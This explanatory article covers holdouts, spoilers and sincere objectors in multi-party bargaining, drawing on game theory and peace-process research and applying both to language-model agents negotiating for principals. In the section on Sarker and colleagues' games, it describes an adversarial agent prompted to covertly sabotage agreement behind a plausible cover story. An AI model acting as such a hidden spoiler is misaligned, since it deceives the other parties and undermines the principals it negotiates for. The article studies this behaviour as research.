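# Holdouts and Spoilers in Multi-Party Negotiation Among AI Agents

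## What is the difference between a holdout, a spoiler and a sincere objector?

When an agreement needs the consent of every party, or nearly every party, one party can stop it by refusing. Parties refuse for different reasons. A *holdout* would gain from the current offer but rejects it to get better terms. A *sincere objector* rejects the offer because accepting would leave that party worse off than no deal. A *spoiler* wants no agreement, whatever the terms, and works to prevent one.

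Economists and political scientists have long studied such refusals among landowners, companies and warring factions. The same problem now arises among AI agents, programs that use a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) to negotiate for a person or organisation, called their *principal*. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, point out that language models already take part in contract discussions and automated negotiations with suppliers. When one of these agents votes no, the others have to decide how to respond. A better offer may win over a sincere objector, but it rewards a holdout for refusing and doesn't change a spoiler's vote.

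### A deal worth 120

Suppose that agents A, B and C can share 120 points if all three agree. Without a deal, each gets only its *fallback*, here 20 points. The fallback is also called the disagreement value, the threshold or the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The *surplus* is the deal's total value minus the sum of the fallbacks, here 120 − 60 = 60 points. A proposes 40 points for each agent. B accepts, but C votes no and asks for 60.

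C has turned down a gain of 20. If A and B give in and split the rest, they keep 30 each, which is 10 more than their fallbacks, so they would rather accept this than lose the deal. C's gain rises from 20 to 40, two thirds of the surplus. This C is a holdout. It brings no more to the deal than A or B does, and its extra 20 is a *rent*, a part of the surplus that a party gets only because the others need its consent.

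Now change one number that A and B cannot see. If C's fallback is 50, accepting 40 would cost it 10, and its refusal is sincere. The surplus has shrunk to 30, and a split of 30, 30 and 60 gives each party an equal gain of 10. The demand that looked like a grab in the first case is an even division of the gains in the second. (Equal gain is one standard of fairness among several; someone who believes in equal shares will find 60 excessive whatever C's fallback.)

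In the third case, C's fallback is 20 again, but an outsider, perhaps a competitor of A, promises C 130 if the talks fail. C is now a spoiler, because it gets 150 from failure and would get less from a deal even if it took the whole 120. It may still ask for 60, since a demand looks better than a flat refusal, but if A and B agreed to that, C would have to find another objection.

| C's situation | C gets without a deal | C's gain from 40 | C's gain from 60 | C is |
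|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fallback as the others | 20 | +20 | +40 | a holdout |
| Better fallback | 50 | −10 | +10 | a sincere objector |
| Outsider pays 130 for failure | 150 | −110 | −90 | a spoiler |

The vote and the demand are the same in all three rows, but the size of the outside payment matters. If the outsider had promised only 50, C would get 70 from failure. C would then need a large share, but a split of 72 for C and 24 each for A and B would leave all three better off. A sincere objector can also be impossible to satisfy in practice. With a fallback of 90, C would accept 95, but A and B would have only 25 left to share and would do better alone. No deal can then benefit all three, and C's refusal does not harm their combined interests.

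C can block the proposal because the example uses a *unanimity rule*, under which a proposal passes only if every party accepts it. Under an *all-but-one rule*, a proposal passes if at most one party rejects it, so A and B could adopt the equal split over C's objection. C's vote would no longer be *pivotal*, because changing it would not change the outcome given the other votes. The holdout would lose its rent, and the C with a fallback of 50 would lose 10 points against its will. Whether a vote is pivotal also depends on how the others vote. If B rejected the split too, B's and C's votes would both be pivotal, because the proposal would pass if either party changed its vote.

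### How language-model agents negotiate

A language-model agent starts from a *prompt*, a text that describes its situation and its task. In the games that Sarker and colleagues built, five parties, among them a company with a project, a ministry that might fund it, local communities and advocacy groups, have to settle five issues such as budget, location and compensation. Each issue has four options, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible packages. The prompt gives each agent the public description of the project, the rules, a role, and private scores for every option. The value of a package *x* to party *i* is the sum of its scores over the issues *k*:

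u_i(x) = Σ_k s_{i,k}(x_k)

The prompt also includes a private threshold, or fallback, which is what the party receives if the talks fail. An agent learns only in general terms what the other parties are likely to care about.

The agents take turns to propose. The proposer names a complete package and gives a public reason for it. The others then vote yes or no without seeing each other's votes, and each gives a public reason. With every action, the model also writes private reasoning in a "scratchpad" that stays out of the public record. The first package to win four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own, becomes the deal. If no package wins four votes within a fixed number of rounds, every party gets its threshold.

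Under this rule, all but one of the agents must accept a package, so one refusal can't block it but two will. An agent that wants the talks to fail therefore needs at least one other agent to refuse, and one way to get that refusal is to propose packages that others will reject.

The games also differ from the 120-point example in that they involve several issues. In that example, every point that C gains above its 40 comes from A or B. With several issues, a village that cares most about location and a ministry that cares most about budget can each give way on what matters less to it. Refusing an acceptable offer may therefore lead the parties to a package that suits everyone better, even if the party that refuses is thinking only of its own score.

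Sarker and colleagues give each agent a motive through its role. A *general* agent is told to pursue its own preferences but to count any deal as a success if it clears the threshold and preserves the agent's main priorities. A *hard-bargaining* agent sets a minimum above its fallback and concedes only when it has evidence that the others are unlikely to offer more. It wants a deal but will refuse offers that would have benefited it, and each of those refusals is a holdout. An *adversarial* agent has a plausible public identity and a private preference for no agreement. It may block every package or only some of them, but its public explanations must fit that identity. If C has a fallback of 20 and is offered 40, a general C should accept, while a hard-bargaining C and an adversarial C might both refuse and give much the same reason.

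These definitions assume that an agent can work out what an offer is worth to it, which language models do not always manage. In the baseline games, GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning switched off reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but in about two thirds of those agreements some party accepted less than its own threshold. With reasoning switched on, the share of such agreements fell to 14.7%. A model that so often accepts a loss can presumably also reject a beneficial offer by mistake, so an agent's refusal may be neither a holdout nor sincere dissent.

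### Holdouts and land

Much of the economic literature on holdouts concerns land assembly, the purchase of neighbouring plots for a single project. In a simple example from Winn and McCarter's *Who's Holding Out?* (2016), two landowners each value their plot at $100,000, and a buyer would pay up to $250,000 for the pair but nothing for either one alone. The surplus is $50,000, and each owner can try to take all of it because each can block the project. If one sells at $100,000, the other can ask for as much as $150,000. If both ask for $150,000, the total is more than the buyer will pay, and the project fails although everyone stood to gain from it.

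*An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) defines the holdout problem as the strategic delay of an agreement by someone who hopes to capture more of the surplus. In its laboratory experiments, the tactic was profitable on average. Winn and McCarter treat the problem as a special case of the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which too many owners can each forbid the use of a resource, and they mention drug patents and blocks of broadcast spectrum as examples besides land.

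An owner may also refuse because the land is worth more to her than the price. If one of the two landowners valued her parcel at $160,000, the parcels would be worth $260,000 to their owners and $250,000 to the buyer, and the land would be better left as it is. The buyer does not know what the parcels are worth to the sellers, so he cannot tell whether a refusal is sincere or strategic. In Winn and McCarter's model, a buyer who thinks the refusal is sincere concludes that he bid too low and raises his offer. If he thinks it is strategic, he repeats the old offer, and if he is unsure, he raises it by less. A holdout who would have been content with the first offer therefore profits from refusing only if the buyer thinks she may be sincere and the expected raise outweighs what she loses by the delay.

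### Spoilers and civil wars

Stephen John Stedman of Stanford University introduced the term "spoiler" in research on civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) applies it to leaders and factions that see an emerging peace as a threat to their power, outlook or interests and use violence to wreck it. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi, the leader of the rebel movement UNITA, refused to accept the result of the 1992 election, after which the war resumed and about 300,000 people died. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO also stalled on its commitments and threatened to go back to war, but eventually accepted an election defeat and disarmed after the United Nations had met costly demands.

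To explain why some such parties come round and others do not, Stedman (2000), in the book version of *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, distinguished three types by what they want and how firmly they want it:

- *Limited* spoilers have limited aims, such as the redress of a grievance, a share of power or security for their followers. They may refuse to bargain over these aims and make heavy sacrifices for them, but the other parties can conceivably meet them.
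- *Greedy* spoilers have aims that expand when refusal carries little cost or risk and contract when it carries more. A settlement can include them if it meets their limited aims and something restrains them from adding new demands.
- *Total* spoilers want total power, and their aims do not change. They may sign an agreement, but only to gain an advantage in a fight that they intend to continue, so in Stedman's view the guardians of a peace must defeat them or push them to the margins.

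Stedman's types of spoiler span all three cases of the 120-point example. Only the total spoiler corresponds to the C that profits from failure. A limited spoiler whose demands the others could meet is more like the C that cannot accept less than 50. The greedy spoiler is close to a holdout, and might ask for 60, get it, and then ask for 70. Stedman's "spoiler" is therefore broader than the term defined at the start, except that it requires violence, which has no counterpart in a vote among software agents.

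His distinction between outside and inside spoilers carries over more directly. *Outside* spoilers attack a peace process they are not part of, usually openly. *Inside* spoilers sign up to the process but then fail to meet key obligations, and they have reason to hide their intentions and comply just enough to convince the others of their goodwill. The adversarial agent in Sarker and colleagues' games is an inside spoiler because it takes part in the negotiation under a cover story.

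Stedman's advice to mediators depends on diagnosing the type of spoiler correctly. Karin Aggestam, a political scientist at Lund University, argues in a chapter of Newman and Richmond's *Challenges to peacebuilding* (2006) that spoiling is hard to tell apart from competitive bargaining. A tough negotiator with honest intentions also makes threats, draws red lines and holds back concessions, and the other side may well read this as deceit. She adds that parties change their aims during a peace process, so a label that fitted at the start may mislead later, and the categories are of little use for prediction. Sometimes a party's motive becomes known too late to matter. Yitzhak Shamir, as Israel's prime minister, accepted an American invitation to the 1991 Madrid peace conference. Aggestam recounts that after losing the next election, he admitted he had gone mainly to escape American pressure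 and had meant to drag out the talks indefinitely.

Newman and Richmond go further and treat spoiling as a tactic that any party may use. They warn that calling a party a spoiler may serve one side in the conflict, because a peace process can be unfair and a party may have rational grounds to object to its terms. Stedman had allowed for some of this. His limited spoilers may have real grievances, and he wanted mediators to check whether claims of fear or injustice were true. But using the same word for a faction with a grievance and a faction that wants total power can lead people to treat the first like the second.

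With AI agents, this criticism applies less to the researchers running an experiment than to the agents negotiating in it. The researchers write each agent's role, so they know which one is meant to prevent a deal. Aggestam's worry about shifting aims therefore has less force, at least as long as the model keeps to its instructions. The other agents are in the mediator's position. They see packages, votes and public reasons, but as Sarker and colleagues note, they cannot directly determine whether a rejection is sabotage or comes from a demanding but honest counterpart.

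## How does a veto earn a larger share when everyone's interests are known?

Now suppose A and B in the 120-point example know that C's fallback is 20. C can still reject 40 and ask for 60, but A and B will concede only if they expect C to keep refusing. Whether they expect this depends on how much C loses by refusing and who makes the next offer.

### Dividing a fixed sum by vote

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, built the model from which most work on this question starts. A group has to divide a sum worth 1. In each round, one party is chosen at random, with equal probability, to propose a division, and everyone votes on it. If enough parties accept, the game ends. If not, a new round begins with a new random choice of proposer, and any share agreed later is worth less. The *discount factor* δ is the fraction of its value that a share keeps after one round of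 delay. With δ = 0.9, a share of 0.5 agreed one round later is worth 0.45 now. If the parties never agree, they get nothing, so each party's fallback is zero and the whole sum is surplus.

The model has many equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no party can gain by changing only its own. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory work on the model, almost any division can be an equilibrium if there are enough parties and they are patient enough. Economists therefore usually look for *stationary* equilibria, in which proposals and votes do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

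Suppose there are three identical parties, δ = 0.9, and the first proposal always passes in the stationary equilibrium. Before the draw, each party expects a third of the sum. A party that helps defeat a proposal again expects a third, but one round later, so refusing is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. This is the party's *continuation value*. It will accept any offer of at least 0.3 and reject anything lower, so a proposer has no reason to offer more.

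Under unanimity, the proposer gives 0.3 to each of the other two parties and keeps 0.4. Under majority rule, it needs only one other vote, so it gives 0.3 to one party and nothing to the other, and keeps 0.7. In both cases it keeps more than the 0.3 it could expect if its proposal failed, so it makes an offer that passes, as assumed at the start. In general, when a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, the proposer gives δ/n to each of the *q* − 1 other parties whose votes it needs and keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

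The veto has value here to a party that is not proposing. Under unanimity that party gets 0.3 for certain, while under majority rule it gets either 0.3 or nothing, 0.15 on average. The difference comes out of the proposer's share. But all three are equally likely to propose, so each party's expected share is a third under either rule, and a veto that they all hold gives none of them an advantage.

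The result changes if only one party has a veto. Let any two votes pass a proposal, provided that one of them is C's. Write V for what C expects before the draw and w for what A and B each expect:

V = (1/3)(1 − 0.9w) + (2/3)(0.9V)

w = (1/3)(1 − 0.9V) + (1/6)(0.9w)

When A or B proposes, it must offer C 0.9V. When C proposes, it can choose between A and B, so each of them has only a 50% chance of receiving 0.9w. Solving for the expected shares gives V ≈ 0.73 for C and w ≈ 0.13 for each of A and B. C therefore expects more than five times as much as either of the others, although it contributes nothing that they don't. Most of C's share is rent.

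C gets its larger share without refusing any offer. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* notes that the theory predicts immediate agreement in committees with or without a veto player. A refusal would only postpone what C can already get. If C turned down 0.3 under unanimity and asked for 0.4, A and B would know that C would accept 0.3 in the next round, so they would have no reason to offer more now. A veto alone therefore explains how a party can get a larger share for its consent, but it does not explain delay.

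This prediction applies to a *closed rule*, under which the group votes on a proposal as it stands. Under an *open rule*, another member may first offer an amendment, and then even the basic model can produce delay. Britz and Gersbach (2026) re-examined the open-rule version in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

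### When one party has a better fallback

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, gave the parties different fallbacks. In their version, a failed proposal leads to another round with probability δ. Otherwise the talks break down, and each party *i* gets its fallback r_i. The risk of breakdown replaces the loss from delay as the reason to settle.

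Under unanimity, the parties agree at once if their fallbacks add up to no more than the sum on offer. Party *i* can then expect

y_i = r_i + (1 − Σ_j r_j)/n

which is its own fallback plus an equal share of the surplus. In the 120-point example, this is the split that gives everyone an equal gain. With its fallback in plain view, C can thus get 60 if it has a real alternative worth 50, and it can't expect 60 if it has not. (The formula gives averages over who proposes. The proposer does somewhat better than the others, but its advantage disappears as the risk of breakdown approaches zero.)

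A better fallback always raises a party's expected payoff under unanimity, because every proposer has to buy every vote, however expensive. Under any other rule, a proposer can leave out the party whose vote costs most. Miller and colleagues calculated what this means for three parties that share 100 tokens, with a one-in-three risk of breakdown after each failed proposal:

| Fallbacks | Expected payoffs under unanimity | Expected payoffs under majority rule |
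|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 0, 20, 40 | 13, 33, 53 | 43, 34, 24 |
| 0, 0, 60 | 13, 13, 73 | 38, 38, 25 |

In the last row, C is again the party with a fallback of 60. Under majority rule, A and B will each vote for an offer of 25 tokens, while C requires 37, so A and B always make their offers to each other. C gets something only when it proposes, which happens a third of the time. It then gives 25 tokens to one of the others and keeps 75, so it averages 25, far less than the 60 it would get if the talks failed.

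C would even vote for an offer of 37. A no vote has a one-in-three chance of ending the talks, which would give C its fallback of 60. Otherwise the talks continue and C expects 25, so voting no is worth (1/3 × 60) + (2/3 × 25) ≈ 37. Under majority rule, a party can therefore vote for a deal that is worth less to it than its fallback. Miller and colleagues also show that, under rules short of unanimity, a deal can leave every party worse off than a breakdown would, including those that voted for it.

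The party with the best fallback never has the highest expected payoff under such rules when agreement is immediate. Miller and colleagues review earlier theoretical work in which patience has a similar effect. A more patient party loses less by waiting, which raises its expected payoff under unanimity but can lower it under majority rule. A party with a veto therefore wants the others to believe that it can do without a deal, and it has reason to exaggerate this if they cannot check.

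### Buying consent from one owner at a time

In the cases so far, the parties vote on a complete division. A buyer who needs several plots of land or several patents often signs a separate contract with each owner instead, and pays on signing. By the time the buyer reaches the last owner, the earlier payments can't be recovered, so there is more left to bargain over.

Suppose a buyer needs three plots for a project worth 120, the plots are worth nothing to their owners, and the buyer approaches the owners in a fixed order. In each bargain, the buyer and the owner split equally what they stand to gain. When the buyer reaches the last owner, 120 is at stake because the other two plots are useless without the third, so the last owner gets 60. When bargaining with the second owner, the buyer expects to have only 60 left after that final payment, so the second owner gets 30. That leaves 30 to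 split with the first owner, so the first owner and the buyer each get 15. The last owner gets four times as much as the first for an identical plot.

This way of bargaining destroys the deal in Winn and McCarter's example from the previous section, where two plots are worth $100,000 each to their owners and $250,000 as a pair to the buyer. Once the buyer owns one plot, the second sale would create a gain of $150,000. Splitting that gain equally sets the second plot's price at $175,000, which leaves the buyer at most $75,000 for the first plot. The first owner won't sell for less than $100,000, so a buyer who foresees this never starts, and the $50,000 surplus is lost.

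Owners who understand the sequence want to be last. *The Hold-Out Problem* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2000) argues that this advantage gives owners a reason to delay the start of talks. In *A model of seller holdout* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2004), two sellers each decide whether to join the negotiations, and holdout means that at least one stays away from the first round. Holdout occurs in equilibrium only if the sellers' objects are complements, meaning the buyer values them more together than separately. Stronger complementarity makes holdout more likely and increases the value it destroys.

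Cai (2000), in *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, studied a buyer who bargains with one seller at a time and signs binding contracts for cash. If the players are patient enough, agreement may take a long time, and the delay can grow quickly with the number of sellers. With many sellers, there can even be an equilibrium in which they never reach agreement. But Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022), in *Collective Hold-Up*, point out that Cai's model also has equilibria without delay, and that the equilibria with delay depend on offers that treat similar sellers differently.

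Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2008) found in *Multi-person Bargaining With Complementarity* that the buyer can do badly even when negotiating with all the remaining sellers at once, rather than one at a time. The outcome depends on how much the project is worth without the last one or two objects. If it is worth nothing with two missing and less than half its full value with one missing, both of the last two sellers are indispensable. A very patient buyer then ends up with almost nothing. In practice, this may mean that nobody begins the project, since most projects have some start-up cost.

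If the project is worth more than half its full value with one object missing, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer acquires all the objects at once and keeps the whole gain. A buyer who holds all but one of the objects can credibly go ahead without the last, so the last seller has little bargaining power. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta conclude that strategic holdout is a less general obstacle than earlier models suggested. But their conclusion rests on the existence of an efficient equilibrium, and when a model has several equilibria, the parties may not reach the efficient one.

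*Bargaining for Assembly* (Sarkar and Gupta, 2022) makes the same point with maps of plots. If a government needs three adjacent plots from a row of four, it can build on plots 1 to 3 or on plots 2 to 4. The owners of plots 2 and 3 are "critical" because both options include their land, while the owners at the two ends compete with each other. A patient buyer can take the full surplus within two rounds only if no owner is critical and at least two suitable sets of plots tie for the lowest total value to their owners. A party's power to hold out thus depends on whether the others can replace it, so a formal right to refuse may be worth little.

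Iaryczower and Oliveros show that delay does not disappear when the buyer needs only some of the sellers. In their model, the buyer might be a lobbyist who needs the support of *q* legislators out of a larger number *n* and meets them one by one in random order. At each meeting, chance decides which side makes the offer. The more often the legislators make it, the stronger their bargaining position.

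Legislators who settle late can then extract a large part of what the deal is worth, so the lobbyist won't pay much to those who settle early. Each legislator would rather wait, but the lobbyist doesn't need all of them, so anyone who waits may also miss the final payments. When the prize is large enough and the legislators' bargaining position is strong enough, the early deals are delayed, and the delay grows without limit as the prize becomes more valuable to the lobbyist. The legislators lose so much from the delay that they would be better off giving up a considerable part of their bargaining power.

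This mechanism cannot arise in the negotiation games of Sarker and colleagues, because the agents vote on complete packages and nobody receives anything until a package passes. It could arise where an AI agent has to collect separate binding contracts from suppliers or rights holders.

### Declaring a minimum in advance

Delay can also arise when the parties vote on a complete division, if they can bind themselves before the vote. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) takes this idea from Thomas Schelling, who described in 1956 how a negotiator can gain by limiting its own options. A government may make a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break, or send a delegate authorized to accept only certain terms. Such a *commitment* can fail, for example when new information undermines the government's stated reason for its position, giving it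 an excuse to retreat.

The model adds one step to Baron and Ferejohn's. At the start of each round, every party declares a minimum share. Each declaration then binds with probability ρ, independently of the others. A party whose declaration binds must reject any lower offer in that round, while the other parties can accept any offer. Everyone sees which declarations bind before the proposer is chosen at random. If the round ends without a deal, the commitments lapse and the parties start again.

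Take three parties under unanimity, with δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. Suppose first that they are moderate and each declares a minimum of one third. These demands are compatible, so the first proposal passes even if all three minimums bind, and the continuation value is 0.3 as before. But whenever a party's minimum does not bind, it accepts 0.3 instead of 0.333, and the proposer keeps the difference of 0.033.

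C can try to capture that difference by declaring 0.367 instead. The change affects C's payoff only when its own declaration binds. In that case, there is a 1/4 chance that both of the other minimums bind too. C's higher demand then can't be met, the round fails, and C gets its continuation value of 0.3 instead of 0.333. With probability 3/4, at least one of the others is free, and C collects an extra 0.033 if it is not the proposer, which is true two times out of three. (As proposer, it would have collected the money anyway.) When its declaration binds, C therefore gains 0.033 with probability 1/2 and loses 0.033 with probability 1/4, so the higher demand raises its expected payoff. A and B have the same reason to raise their demands, so the moderate arrangement is not stable.

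The result reverses if commitments are more reliable. C gains by deviating only if (2/3)(1 − ρ²) is greater than ρ², which requires ρ to be below √(2/5), or about 0.63. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that below this value every stationary equilibrium of the three-party game involves some delay, whether or not the parties make equal demands.

At the other extreme, each party demands as much as the other two would concede if neither of them were bound. With ρ = 0.5, this demand is 0.455 and the continuation value is 0.273. The sum 0.455 + 0.273 + 0.273 is 1, apart from rounding, so a deal can meet only one such demand. With two, the smallest shares the parties will accept add up to 1.18, more than the 1 available.

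| Declarations that bind | Probability | What happens in the round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | Deal: the proposer gets 0.455, the others 0.273 each |
| One | 3/8 | Deal: the bound party gets 0.455, the others 0.273 each |
| Two | 3/8 | No deal |
| Three | 1/8 | No deal |

Each round has a 50% chance of ending in agreement. The expected value of the sum, discounted for delay, is 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.909, so delay destroys about 9% of the surplus. Each party expects 0.303, less than the third it would get if nobody made a commitment.

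No party can do better by changing its own demand. If C asked for more than 0.455, no deal would be possible even with A and B both free. If C asked for less, agreement would become more likely only if the demand left room for a second bound party, which would require lowering it to 0.273. But C can get 0.273 by letting the round fail, so it would give up the chance of 0.455 and gain nothing. This reasoning holds for any δ and ρ, so an inefficient equilibrium always exists under unanimity.

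At ρ = 0.5, Miettinen and Vanberg's formulas yield a milder equilibrium as well as the one with the 9% loss. In the milder one, each party demands about 0.352, and a round fails only if all three declarations bind, which happens one time in eight. The resulting delay reduces the surplus by about 1.4%. The model does not determine which of these equilibria the parties will reach.

More reliable commitments widen the range of outcomes. At ρ = 0.9, moderate demands of a third are stable and waste none of the surplus, but the most aggressive equilibrium produces a deal in fewer than 3% of rounds and destroys 78% of the surplus. When ρ is close to zero, every equilibrium is close to the one without commitments.

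Additional parties make matters worse in two ways. The moderate equilibrium requires

ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1))

which is about 0.82 for five parties and 0.92 for ten, because in a larger group it is more likely that somebody's commitment fails and leaves money for the others to chase. The most aggressive equilibrium also gets slower, since all the commitments but one have to fail before a deal is possible. With five parties, δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the parties agree in about 19% of rounds and lose 30% of the surplus.

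### Why every other rule removes the delay

Under majority rule, a party that declares a high minimum risks being left out. Suppose A proposes, and B and C are both bound to a demand of 0.4. A needs only one of them and picks at random, so each has an even chance of getting nothing. If C asks for 0.39 instead, A is certain to choose C. B then has a reason to go lower still, and the undercutting continues until neither demand exceeds the continuation value of 0.3. As in Baron and Ferejohn's model, the parties agree immediately, with 0.7 going to the proposer and 0.3 to one partner.

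Miettinen and Vanberg prove that this holds for any number of parties and for every rule that requires fewer than all the votes, even all but one. With five parties and four votes required, a proposer needs only three of the other four and can leave out the one that demands the most, so no party wants to make the highest demand. Only unanimity protects a high demand from this competition. In their model, the losses from delay therefore disappear as soon as one party can no longer block a deal alone, rather than falling gradually as the rule becomes less strict.

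The theorem depends on each proposal going to all the parties at once. Iaryczower and Oliveros found that legislators who sell their support to a lobbyist one at a time can cause delay even when the lobbyist doesn't need all of them. Efficiency in this model also means only that no time is lost. Under majority rule, one of the three parties gets nothing. That party is no worse off than if the talks had failed, because every fallback is zero. But if C had a fallback of 50, a deal that gave it less would leave it worse off. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that their model omits such harm to outvoted members, and anyone arguing for the all-but-one rule has to account for it.

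Two further assumptions limit what the model can explain. The first is that a commitment lasts for one round at most, because otherwise the number of situations to analyse would grow exponentially with the number of parties. An AI agent whose principal writes a minimum into its prompt may instead stay bound for the whole negotiation, much like a delegate with a fixed mandate. The second concerns the timing of rounds. If rounds follow very quickly and the parties can renew their commitments each time, a commitment rarely fails before the next vote. Moderate demands then become stable, but so do aggressive ones that leave the parties with almost nothing, so fast negotiation by software would not by itself remove the problem.

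The other assumption is that nobody has private information. Every party knows the others' fallbacks and which minimums are binding. A party that rejects 0.4 because it has committed to a minimum of 0.455 is a holdout, since 0.4 is more than it can expect from waiting. The others know this, but they still cannot get its vote for less than 0.455 in that round. A refusal can therefore delay a deal even when everyone knows the motive.

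## Why does refusing pay when nobody can see what a party would accept?

In this version of the 120-point example, C again refuses an offer of 40, but A and B know only that C's fallback is either 20 (a holdout) or 50 (a sincere objector).

### Copying a sincere objector

Suppose A and B take any refusal as proof that C's fallback is 50 and respond with an offer of 60. Before they can make it, the talks collapse with probability *b*, perhaps because a principal loses patience. A C with a fallback of 20 gets 40 by accepting. By refusing, it expects

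(1 − b) × 60 + b × 20 = 60 − 40b

which is more than 40 whenever *b* is below one half. With a 10% risk of collapse, C expects 56.

A and B may be less trusting, raising the offer only with probability *p* and otherwise repeating 40. Refusing is then better than accepting as long as *b* is below p/(1 + p). With an even chance of a raise, refusing is worth a risk of up to one third, and with a one-in-four chance, a risk of up to one fifth. When another round carries little risk, a holdout can gain by refusing even if it probably won't convince A and B to raise the offer.

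A C with a fallback of 50 has to refuse 40, whatever the risk of collapse. Announcing that fallback wouldn't prove it is sincere, because a holdout with a fallback of 20 would also claim 50. If the talks collapse when 60 is on offer, the sincere objector loses 10 points and the holdout loses 40, so the sincere objector can keep refusing for longer. It therefore has to refuse and wait to show that its fallback is really 50, even though a deal at 60 would suit everyone from the start.

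How much harm this does depends on what A and B believe about C. Suppose they act together, their second offer is final, and they can offer C either 40 or 60. If they offer 60, C accepts whether it is sincere or a holdout, and they keep 60. If they repeat 40, they keep 80 if C is a holdout but get only their fallback of 40 if C is sincere. The higher offer is worth making only if they think C is at least 50% likely to be sincere.

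Now suppose that one C in three has the fallback of 50 and that the risk of collapse is 20%. If holdouts always refused, A and B would still see a one-third chance that a refusal was sincere, so they would repeat their offer of 40 and holding out would be pointless. But holdouts would gain by refusing if they never did so, because A and B would treat every refusal as sincere and raise their offer. In equilibrium, a holdout therefore refuses half the time, which makes half of all refusals sincere, and A and B raise their offer after a quarter of refusals.

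This uncertainty hurts the sincere objector. Without imitators, it would get 60 whenever the talks survived, which is 80% of the time. With them, it gets 60 only 20% of the time and otherwise ends up with no deal. The holdout gets 40 on average, the same as it would get by accepting at once.

A and B might try to tell holdouts from sincere objectors by raising their offer only after several refusals. If each refusal carries a 20% risk of collapse, four carry a 59% risk, which a sincere objector would accept but a holdout would not. Three refusals would be too few, because a holdout would still gain by accepting the 49% risk. With four, most deals with sincere objectors would collapse. Also, if only sincere objectors refuse, A and B have no reason to wait after the first refusal, so they would have to commit to waiting in advance.

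### What a yes vote gives away

In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) worked out how the voting rule changes the incentive to imitate. In their model, one party makes all the proposals and two others respond. Each responder has a low or a high fallback, with equal probability, and only that responder knows which. If the first proposal fails, the talks either break down or go to a second and final round.

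In this example, A proposes how to share 100 points with B and C. A has a fallback of zero, and B and C each have a fallback of 10 or 40. If the first proposal fails, there is a 20% risk that the negotiation breaks down. In the second round, no later offer depends on how anyone votes, so each responder accepts any offer that is at least its fallback.

Under unanimity, suppose A first offers 40 to C, which C accepts whatever its fallback, and a smaller amount to B. If B refuses, A concludes that B's fallback is 40. A then does best to offer 40 to B and only 10 to C, which leaves A 50 points if C's fallback is 10, or 25 on average. Offering both responders 40 would leave A a certain 20.

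If B's fallback is really 10, B benefits from A's mistake. In the second round, B gets 40 if C accepts and 10 if C doesn't, an average of 25. With a 20% risk that talks break down first and leave B with 10, refusing is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 22. B therefore holds out for 22, although A could have secured its vote with 10 if A had known B's fallback.

B needs an even larger offer to vote yes when its vote may not decide the outcome. Suppose A offers both responders less than 40, and each accepts only if its fallback is 10. Half the time, C's fallback is 40 and the proposal fails however B votes. A yes from B then only reveals that B's fallback is low, and the next offer to B will be 10 instead of 40. B would therefore need 58 points to vote yes, more than the 40 that would satisfy it even with a high fallback. A party can thus vote against a proposal that it would like to see pass.

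A can guarantee agreement only by offering both responders 40, which leaves it with 20. It does better on average by offering 22 to B and 40 to C, which earns it 29, so it takes the risk. The talks then fail 30% of the time, even though a deal that benefits everyone always exists. A responder with a fallback of 40 never gets more than 40, so hidden information benefits only responders with a lower fallback, which A can't tell apart from those with a fallback of 40.

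Under majority rule, A needs only one responder to accept. A refusal still suggests a high fallback, but A can now turn to the other responder. Suppose A offers B 8 points and C nothing. If B refuses and the talks continue, A gives C 40 points for its vote and B gets nothing. Even if B's fallback is 40, it can expect only 0.2 × 40 = 8 points from refusing, so it accepts, and A keeps 92.

This removes the holdout's advantage but harms the sincere objector. If B's fallback is 40, B has voted for a deal that leaves it 32 points worse off than no deal, and C may have lost 40 points. The extreme split also depends on Piazolo and Vanberg selecting, from several equilibria, the one the proposer likes best, as if A could announce in advance whom it would turn to next and the responders would believe it.

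In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, the published version of the model, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) conclude that a proposer must offer more for each vote under unanimity and that delay and disagreement are more likely, except under very restrictive conditions. But the model assumes that there is always enough to satisfy both responders, even if both have high fallbacks, an assumption Piazolo and Vanberg acknowledge is restrictive. Unanimity would look better if the model included cases in which no deal can benefit everyone and a veto prevents a harmful one.

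Majority rule can also make it harder for the proposer to learn what the others want. Piazolo and Vanberg cite a model by Chen and Eraslan (2014) in which the responders can talk before the proposer makes its only offer. Because the responders compete to be included, they may reveal less than they would under unanimity, and the proposer may end up worse off.

Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) tested their predictions in a laboratory experiment, described in *Legislative bargaining with private information: experimental evidence comparing unanimity and majority rule*. As in the theory, a proposer had two rounds to win votes from two responders with secret fallbacks, and the talks could break down between rounds. Agreement required one responder's vote in one group of negotiations (majority rule) and both votes in the other (unanimity). Under unanimity, responders did vote no to signal a high fallback,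 and agreement was less likely than under majority rule.

The results under majority rule only partly matched the theory, which predicts that responders will be reluctant to refuse because they fear being excluded. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unanimity encourages strategic refusal than that majority rule eliminates it.

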